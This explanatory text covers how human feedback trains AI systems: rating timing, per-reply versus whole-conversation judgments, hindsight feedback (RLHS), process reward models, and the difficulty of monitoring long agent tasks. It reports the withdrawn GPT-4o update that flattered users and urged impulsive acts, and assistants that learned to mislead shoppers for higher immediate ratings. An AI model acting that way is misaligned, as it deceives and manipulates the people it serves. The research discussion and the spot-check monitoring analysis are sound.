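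Bewley and Lecue used looping videos to weaken the peak-end effect when people compared whole episodes. They showed the videos side by side because, when people watch one after another, the first can become a reference point for the second. Watching a video also takes time, so the experience of judging it has its own peak and end. A still picture, such as a map of the robot's route, would avoid this by showing every step at once, but it leaves out anything that is hard to draw.

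Looping an episode probably reduces the end effect more than the peak effect. People watching an endless loop stop whenever they have made up their minds, so the last moment they see could come from anywhere in the episode. But if the robot drops a plate, they see it drop on every pass. Repetition could make them remember the drop better, or it could give them time to notice how well the rest went.

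Bewley and Lecue didn't test whether looping the video removes the end effect. Researchers could test this by showing the video once to some people and on a loop to others, with the order of the robot's tasks reversed for half of each group. If looping works, the order should matter less in the looping group. Looping also wouldn't stop people from judging things that aren't in the video. Bewley and Lecue warn that people may respond to what the agent nearly did, or to what they expect it to do next.

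### Human raters and simulated ones

Researchers often test reward learning with a simulated rater, a program that always answers according to the true score. Bewley and Lecue used both simulated and human raters in four simple tasks. With about 600 comparisons from the simulated rater, new agents performed as well as, or slightly worse than, agents that had learned directly from the true score. The researchers then showed the same recorded episodes to 62 people, whose comparisons worked nearly as well for balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, but failed for steering a robot car to a goal and for crossing a maze to reach food.

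The agent learned to get most of the way through the maze but then had no incentive to continue, because the reward model gave the whole upper third a high reward, including the part without food. Bewley and Lecue suspect that the learner confused reaching the upper third with reaching the food, since most recorded agents that did the first went on to do the second. A whole-episode comparison doesn't show which of the two led to the preference, and their method spreads the credit evenly over all the steps. A person clicking when the agent reached the food would have distinguished them.

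This can't be the whole explanation, because agents trained on the simulated rater's answers nearly matched the originals, even though the rater judged the same episodes and the same method spread the credit. Something about the human answers must have made the problem worse. People did not know the exact score, and they may have seen little difference between an agent that stopped just short of the food and one that reached it. They may also have given too much weight to a striking moment.

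Success with a simulated rater is therefore weak evidence about whether live ratings or later judgments work better with people. A typical simulated rater compares episodes by adding up their step rewards without error. It has no reaction time, fatigue or uneven memory, so the two kinds of feedback can't disagree. A more useful simulation would delay the live ratings by a varying number of seconds and base the comparisons partly on the worst and last moments. Researchers could then measure how large each fault has to be before the other kind of feedback works better.

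Bewley and Lecue also had one person compare episodes while the agent was still learning. When the comparisons stopped after 100 episodes, the spacecraft learned to approach the ground too fast and crashed, because the reward model gave high rewards for being low but didn't account for speed. When they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the person could respond to this behavior, and the spacecraft learned to slow down. The same change fixed a similar fault in the maze. These results may be partly luck, since they come from one person and a single run of each version. But they suggest that people can correct an agent's new mistakes without rating it live, as long as they keep judging its latest episodes.

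## Feedback on language-model assistants by reply, by step and by outcome

Companies that run language-model assistants such as ChatGPT can easily keep collecting judgments of the assistants' latest behaviour, because people use them every day and can rate them in several ways as they go.

| Kind of feedback | When people give it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | During the conversation | One finished reply |
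| Choice between two candidate replies | During the conversation | The next reply |
| Short rating prompt | During the session | The last few replies, or the session so far |
| Rating of a conversation | After it ends | All the replies together |
| Labels on a written solution | After the solution is finished | One step at a time |

Responses to a short rating prompt are the hardest to interpret. A programmer asked to rate a coding assistant mid-session may be judging its last answer or the whole past hour.

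Whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down counts as per-step feedback depends on what the company is training. In a conversation, each reply is one step. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training in which a model writes responses to a prompt, and high-scoring responses become more likely. Here the reply is the whole episode, so the rating gives the learner no information about which sentence prompted it or how the rest of the conversation went.

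### Which replies decide the overall rating

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022), 51 users asked questions of their own, and 25 other people played the search assistant. After each of 1,131 conversations, the user rated every reply in order on a scale from 0 to 4, then rated the conversation as a whole. The researchers took pairs of conversations by the same user, one satisfactory overall and one not, and tested whether the ratings of single replies could identify the better one more often than guessing, which would be right half the time.

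| Ratings used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Average of the user's own reply ratings | 87% |
| The same, with replies weighted by their position | 88% |
| Average of outsiders' reply ratings | 67% |
| Outsiders' ratings of the whole conversation | 65% |

Who gave the ratings mattered much more than how the researchers combined them. The outside raters read the same conversations but sometimes missed what had annoyed the user, such as a slow answer or an aggressive tone.

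The 87 per cent figure probably overstates how well the average rating reflects users' judgement of a whole conversation. Users rated the whole just after rating its parts, so they may have averaged their own ratings, as Ariely's participants seem to have done with pain. The conversations also had only about three assistant turns each, so one bad reply could be both the worst and the last, and also lower the average. Satisfactory conversations were slightly longer than unsatisfactory ones, perhaps because good answers led to more questions. A longer conversation is therefore not worse in the way that longer pain is.

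Studies differ on whether early or late replies matter more. Chu and colleagues made better predictions from the outsiders' ratings when they gave early replies more weight. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, by Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), paid participants chatted with one of four chatbots, marked each reply as it arrived for qualities such as being interesting, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after about six replies. Marks on later replies predicted the final rating better than marks on earlier ones, which the researchers interpret as a possible recency bias.

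The tasks may explain the difference. A search user's first question is often the main one, whereas these chats opened with greetings, which reveal little about a chatbot's quality. A participant who marks the sixth reply may also be reacting to the conversation before it, for example if the reply contradicts an earlier one. Later marks would then predict the final rating well because they already reflect part of the participant's judgment of the whole conversation.

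In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022), outside annotators judged 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Success in the final turn affected their judgements more than the earlier turns did. When the recommender failed to suggest anything suitable within the first three exchanges, annotators still found 64 per cent of the conversations satisfactory. Although this looks like duration neglect, it may be reasonable, since someone who wants a film for the evening may care more about finding one than about two wasted suggestions.

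The effect of the worst reply on overall satisfaction is the least studied, and nobody here has properly tested whether one terrible reply spoils a conversation. Chu and colleagues tested the lowest rating within a run of consecutive messages, not within the whole conversation. *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that the best answer's score predicted overall satisfaction slightly better than other ways of summarising the scores did. However, it scored answers by their relevance instead of asking users to rate them, and every summary agreed with users' overall satisfaction less than 60 per cent of the time.

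If different people rated the replies and the whole conversation, users couldn't average their own reply ratings to get an overall one. In *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020), annotators rate single replies and users rate whole conversations. The annotators don't have to keep track of how the conversation has gone, which makes their work easier but could hide a fault that builds up over several replies. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) combines an average of estimated reply ratings with details of the last reply to predict 1,042 whole-conversation ratings. Only ten users gave those ratings, so their personal habits could strongly affect the result.

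### Comparing chatbots reply by reply

Smith and colleagues also compared choices made during a conversation with choices made afterwards. In one method, participants chose between replies from two chatbots throughout a conversation. In the other, they read two finished conversations and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to.

| Chatbots compared | Expected winner's share, live choices | Expected winner's share, finished conversations |
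|---|---|---|
| Trained further on conversations, or only on forum posts | 93% | 70% |
| Long replies, or no minimum length | 74% | 77% |
| Large model, or small model | 49% | 56% |

Live choices worked much better when one chatbot often wrote replies that made no sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that such replies are obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation but easier to miss when reading one. The comparison therefore varies both when people judge and whether they took part in the conversation. Researchers could separate these two effects by having the same participants compare their own conversations afterwards.

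The 93 per cent figure also partly reflects combining several votes in each conversation. Participants preferred the better chatbot's reply 82 per cent of the time after the first turn, and the researchers then counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot whose replies were chosen more often. If five choices are independent and each favours the better chatbot with a probability of 0.82, the majority will favour it about 96 per cent of the time. Even with the extra votes, each live comparison took an average of 5.7 hours of paid work, against 6.0 hours for comparing finished conversations.

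### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A reply can please a user and still be bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably *sycophantic*. Its replies flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. The assistant's memory of users also made sycophancy worse in some cases. In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had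 blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

This account from the people who trained the model is plausible, but no experiment has been reported to test it. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and doesn't report training the same model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also doesn't report whether users who gave a thumbs-up changed their minds a week later. The case provides little evidence about how rating single replies differs from rating whole conversations, since a flattered user might rate both just as highly.

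It is better evidence about how companies check their models. Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, with positive results. Those tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to win momentary approval could be expected to pass them. Some expert testers, who talk at length with each new model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

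*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs ratings of conversations with the assistant Claude that could disempower users by distorting their view of reality, their value judgments or their actions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. But the share was well below average when the conversations showed that users' value judgments or actions had actually been distorted, and many of these users expressed regret. Users whose view of reality had been distorted still gave more thumbs-up than average, perhaps because they didn't realize their beliefs were false. The comparison is between different users' conversations, so it doesn't show anyone's opinion changing over time.

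### Judging after the consequences

People may regret following an assistant's advice because of what they learn afterwards. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on this, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which shows raters the likely consequences of a reply before they judge it.

The method starts from the difference between two ways of valuing advice:

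$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)].$$

Here $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the user if the true situation is $s$. In the first formula, $b$ is what the user believes after talking to the assistant. In the second, $P$ is the prediction of a *world model*, a program that simulates what will happen. This prediction doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user.

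Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, so buying a set is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. An assistant's sales pitch makes the customer 90 per cent sure that the set has 8K, so the purchase seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chance under the world model is only 20 per cent, the purchase is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An honest assistant that talks the customer out of buying earns 0. The sales pitch therefore gets a higher immediate rating than honesty, but a lower one in hindsight.

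The assistant can't improve the second figure by making the television sound better, but the world model still has to be reasonably accurate. If the model wrongly estimated the chance of 8K at 70 per cent, the purchase would score 0.4, and the assistant would learn to promote the television.

Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise shoppers, using another language model in place of human raters. When this simulated customer rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. When it rated the advice after seeing simulated consequences, both satisfaction and real value rose.

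They then tested the finished models on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half talked to a model trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained on hindsight feedback. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They asked the assistant about three products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep or return their purchase.

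| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings barely showed that one assistant was much worse than the other. For the model trained on immediate feedback, the ratings also did not correlate significantly with the real value of the decision.

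The difference is large, but the test suited the method well. Participants gave their second rating after they learned the exact fact that the assistant might have lied about, and real advice rarely has such a clear result. The assistants' answers were also written in advance, so the 200 people judged only ten sets of answers from each model. Treating their ratings as 200 independent tests makes the result look more certain than it is.

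The study separates the effect of new information from the effect of forgetting unusually well. The same people rated the same assistant twice in one session, so forgetting can hardly explain why the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. Outside the laboratory, people usually learn about the result and forget the conversation over the same period. Someone who rates the assistant two months later knows that the television lacks 8K, but may have forgotten who promised it and blame the shop. Showing people a record of the conversation along with the result would give them the new information without making them rely on memory.

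Judging advice in hindsight also brings back the problem of luck, since good advice can turn out badly. Simulating many possible consequences, instead of relying on the one a real customer experiences, can reduce this problem.

### Labelling the steps of a solution

A mathematical solution can reach the correct final answer by luck when two errors cancel. Labeling only the outcome marks the whole solution as correct, whereas labeling each step exposes both errors. People usually label the steps after the solution is finished, but they don't need to remember it because they have the text in front of them.

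A reward model trained on step labels is called a *process reward model*. Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that step labels and outcome labels led to similar accuracy in final answers, and that step-based feedback mattered mainly for getting the reasoning right. Lightman and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) provide stronger evidence that step labels help to pick out correct solutions. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits both papers with showing that step labels work substantially better, although the earlier result was more mixed.

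Human step labels are expensive, so much recent work tries to replace them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides the methods into human, automated and semi-automated labelling, and describes a trade-off between accurate labels and large numbers of them. One common automated method is Monte Carlo estimation, in which a language model finishes the solution many times from each point and a program counts how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose it makes ten attempts from each point:

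| Starting point | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 8 |
| After step 1 | 8 |
| After step 2 | 8 |
| After step 3 | 1 |
| After step 4 | 1 |

The drop suggests that step 3 contains the mistake. These counts estimate the value of each position, so the change from one to the next is close to an advantage. If the counts were added up as rewards, a solution could score more by adding harmless steps, which is the same error as in the example of the robot that takes the detour with lukewarm coffee. Small changes mean little, because with a true success rate of 80 per cent, ten attempts will often produce seven or nine correct answers by chance.

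Other researchers try to do without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind often failed to find the step where a solution went wrong. Its method, TIPS, trains a model by reinforcement learning with labels only on complete solutions, and the model learns to check individual steps as a by-product. This fits Jia and colleagues' theoretical result about outcome scores, although the assumptions behind that result are hard to meet for language models.

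Mathematics is a favourable case because a program can often check the final answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* points out that in other fields it may be unclear whether an intermediate step is right. For example, an assistant planning a holiday might suggest a cheap flight with a long stopover, and whether that is a mistake depends on the traveller.

### Who watches a long task?

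Agents based on language models now complete tasks that would take a person many hours. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 steps to rewrite a company's booking software, and a programmer needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Checking every step would take almost 17 hours, possibly longer than doing the work by hand. It may also take an expert, because, as *The Critical Horizon* notes, a person can read every step in the agent's full record without knowing whether it is correct.

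Checking every 20th step would take only 50 minutes. If the agent misunderstands a requirement and makes 20 bad steps in a row, the programmer is certain to see one of them. But the programmer has only a 1 in 20 chance of checking a single disastrous step, such as deleting the customer records. Random prompts in daily life are likely to miss rare, brief events for the same reason.

An automated judge can assess every step, but how well it agrees with people depends on whether those people are reviewers reading the conversation or the users themselves. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a language model scored how satisfactory an assistant's replies were, and human reviewers agreed in over 87 per cent of cases. But the reviewers, like the model, had to infer satisfaction from the text, for example from thanks or complaints in the user's next message. *Personalized Turn-Level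 User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judges with 90 users' own ratings of 6,474 replies. The best generic judge correlated with those ratings at only 0.21. A judge that also received a summary of the user's earlier ratings and preferences reached 0.36, but reusing the same user's past ratings reached 0.33, so much of the improvement may come from knowing how generously each user rates.

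The better judge also had trouble identifying replies that dissatisfied users. Its F1 score, which combines the share of these replies it flagged with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.37. If the two shares were equal, it would miss 63 per cent of these replies, and 63 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

A person can still use such a judge if they also check some of the steps it doesn't flag. Suppose it flags 50 of the agent's 2,000 steps. In the same 50 minutes, the programmer could review those 50 and another 50 chosen at random from the remaining 1,950. If one of the random 50 is bad, the best estimate is that the judge missed about 39 bad steps, though the true number could plausibly be from one to about 200. Repeating the check over many tasks would narrow that range.

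Checking afterwards is too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of the customer records. The agent could instead ask the programmer for approval before the few steps it can't undo, and the programmer could review the rest once the work is finished.
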